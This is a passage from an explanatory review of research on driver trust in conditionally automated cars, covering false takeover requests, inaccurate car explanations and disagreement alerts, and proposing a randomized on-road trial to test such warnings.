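*Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2023) tested 74 students in a Level 3 driving simulator. Some received false takeover requests, while others received no request when they met a hazard. All the students rated their trust every 25 seconds. The automation switched off at every request, so the students had to take over even when the request was false. This setup can show how errors affect trust ratings, but not whether drivers would stop obeying the requests.

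The errors in such experiments also come very close together. In *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022), the second, third, fifth and sixth of eight takeover requests were false for one group and missing for another. The researchers chose this pattern to produce different levels of trust, because earlier work had shown that both kinds of error reduce it. Drivers might react differently to four errors spread over a month.

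Drivers' behaviour can also change more slowly than the trust they report. Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, showed 30 videos of takeover situations to 42 people. The system was right 95%, 80% or 70% of the time, and the researchers had led some participants to trust it too much and others too little. The participants' trust ratings soon followed the system's accuracy, but their behaviour still depended on what they had believed at the start. Advertising a warning as highly reliable might therefore influence how drivers use it long after they have noticed its errors.

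### Wrong explanations of sound driving

If a car explains its decisions, people may judge its driving by its explanations. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) tested this online with 232 people, who watched short videos of a simulated car. They saw each scene three times, with the same lawful driving but a different explanation each time. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the correct explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." One wrong version replaced the pedestrian with a cyclist, and another also described the car as merging right.

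| Response | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car (0–10) | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |

All differences between the three versions were statistically significant. Explanations that gave the wrong action lowered confidence in the driving by almost another half a point when the manoeuvre they described would have caused a crash.

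Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that confidence in the driving fell even though the driving had not changed, but the participants may have had good reason. An explanation that names the wrong action is a mismatch between text and driving, and Yu and colleagues found that such mismatches were more common among unsafe plans. An explanation that gives the wrong reason may also be a sign that the car has misread the scene. It is then sensible to lose some confidence, although the experiment can't show how much is appropriate.

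The consistency monitors would miss the version in which only the reason is wrong, because the car does brake as described. People who could see the pedestrian noticed the error, so a passenger may lose trust in the car even though its monitor detected no error.

The effects may be smaller in real cars. Participants saw the correct and incorrect versions of the same scene, which made the errors easy to notice. Their average age was only 23.6. They also had no control over the car, so the experiment measured how people expect to rely on a car rather than how they supervise one.

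### Can a driver use a disagreement?

A driver who hears that two systems disagree still has to find out which one is right, if either is. Suppose 20% of alarms are correct, as in the estimate for the Tesla experiment. In 100 alarms, the primary system then has 20 bad plans and 80 good ones. If the driver corrects 60% of the bad plans and spoils 10% of the good ones, for instance by braking sharply for no reason, 12 situations improve and 8 get worse. If the driver spoils 20% of the good plans, 16 get worse. Assuming that each mistake does as much harm as each correction prevents, the warning helps only if

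P × h > (1 − P) × s

where P is the precision of the alarm, h the share of bad plans the driver corrects and s the share of good plans the driver spoils. At 20% precision, the driver has to be more than four times as likely to correct a bad plan as to spoil a good one.

Time makes a large difference to this judgment. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, studied how drivers respond to a car's suggestions, such as avoiding another vehicle. They asked 315 people to rate the gains and losses of different outcomes, then ran two simulator experiments with 54 people each. The value of a response is

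V = p × G₁ + (1 − p) × G₂

where p is the chance that the suggestion is right, G₁ the gain if it is and G₂ the gain if it isn't. With more than 3.5 seconds to decide, people's choices came close to the best possible value. With less time they fell back on simple rules, such as always avoiding a collision whatever the car suggested.

Such a rule can be reasonable. Suppose braking is worth 10 points if the danger is real and −1 if it isn't, while driving on is worth −10 if the danger is real and 0 if it isn't. Even if the danger is real only 20% of the time, braking averages 1.2 points and driving on averages −2. A disagreement alert is harder to use than a suggestion, because it gives the driver neither a recommended action nor the probability that the alert is right.

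Showing the disagreement could still help because the driver may recognise something that the systems cannot, such as a shadow on the road. An early, quiet message could also get the driver to look up in time. In *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers’ Takeover Performance?*, drivers took about 2 seconds to look up after a takeover alert, but mostly under half a second when they had received a request to watch the road 30 seconds before the takeover. A disagreement alarm could give 30 seconds' notice only of a lasting problem, such as fog.

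Atakishiyev and colleagues likewise argue that explanations could make end-to-end driving safer, though they note that researchers have hardly studied this effect.

However, every message takes attention away from the road. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, drivers who saw both boxes and the planned path rated their awareness 0.45 points lower than those who saw only the boxes. The display that drivers prefer may not be the best one. Kaufman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people preferred to hear only why the car was acting, but drove more safely when they also heard what it was doing.

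A second opinion can also influence people without helping them judge the advice. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), which did not involve driving, gave people an AI's recommendation and a second opinion. How often the two agreed affected how much people relied on the AI, but the stated source of the second opinion did not. If drivers react the same way, disagreement from a poor second system could reduce their trust in a good primary one.

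For an urgent hazard, a message about where to look, such as "Check the road on the right", seems more useful than a picture of two conflicting plans, because the driver can look for the danger without having to judge the software. This is only a plausible design, and an experiment would need to compare it with the alternatives.

### A trial that could settle the question

A convincing trial would randomly assign drivers to two groups and give both the same car with the same supervised automation. The monitor would run in every car but warn only one group. In the other group's cars, it would silently log when it would have issued a warning, so researchers could compare how drivers acted in similar situations with and without one.

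Drivers should use the cars for at least eight weeks. At ten hours of driving a week, a warning with one false alarm an hour would give each driver about 80 false alarms, which is enough to see whether responses slow down between the first week and the last. The study has to use the alarm threshold the manufacturer intends to use in the cars it sells, because a higher alarm rate would produce results faster but test a different product.

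Crashes are too rare to be the main outcome. The driving time each group needs is roughly

T = 7.85 × (r₁ + r₂) ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

where r₁ and r₂ are the hourly rates of the outcome without and with the warning. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If near misses happen once in 100 hours and the warning prevents a quarter of them, each group needs about 22,000 hours, or 275 drivers for eight weeks. Differences between drivers would increase that number. If crashes happen once in 100,000 hours, detecting the same reduction would take about 22 million hours per group.

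The researchers would need to define near misses in advance, for example as moments when the car would hit something within 1.5 seconds if it kept its speed and direction. They should record these outcomes as well:

- **Unnecessary takeovers.** Reviewers who don't know which group a driver belongs to watch the recording. A simulation then continues the car's original plan to estimate what would have happened without the takeover.
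- **Problems without an alarm.** Drivers with the warning may start to treat silence as proof of safety and catch fewer of these.
- **Harm caused by the response.** This includes hard braking, leaving the lane and near misses with vehicles behind.
- **Attention and workload.** Cameras can measure how long drivers look away from the road, and short questionnaires can measure effort.
- **Trust ratings.** These help to explain changes in behaviour but don't count as evidence of safety.

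Feng recommends also recording the moments when a system withheld a warning. Otherwise, warnings may look helpful only because they were given in easier situations or to more responsive drivers.

Near misses on the road may include few dangerous mistakes that the monitor didn't flag. After the eight weeks, every driver should therefore use the same automation in a simulator, where it makes one serious error without a warning. If the drivers who are used to warnings react later than the others, the warnings have weakened their supervision.

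Researchers could also use the simulator to test why warnings work. A third group would receive the same number of alerts at random moments. If these drivers avoided as many hazards as those who received real disagreement alerts, the benefit would come from an occasional reminder to look at the road, which the car could give without a second prediction.

The manufacturer would have to keep the driving software and the monitor unchanged throughout the trial, and the result for one version would not show how the next one performs. For Level 4 cars without a driver, the trial would compare cars that act on the alarm with cars that only record it, and would measure unnecessary stops instead of unnecessary takeovers.
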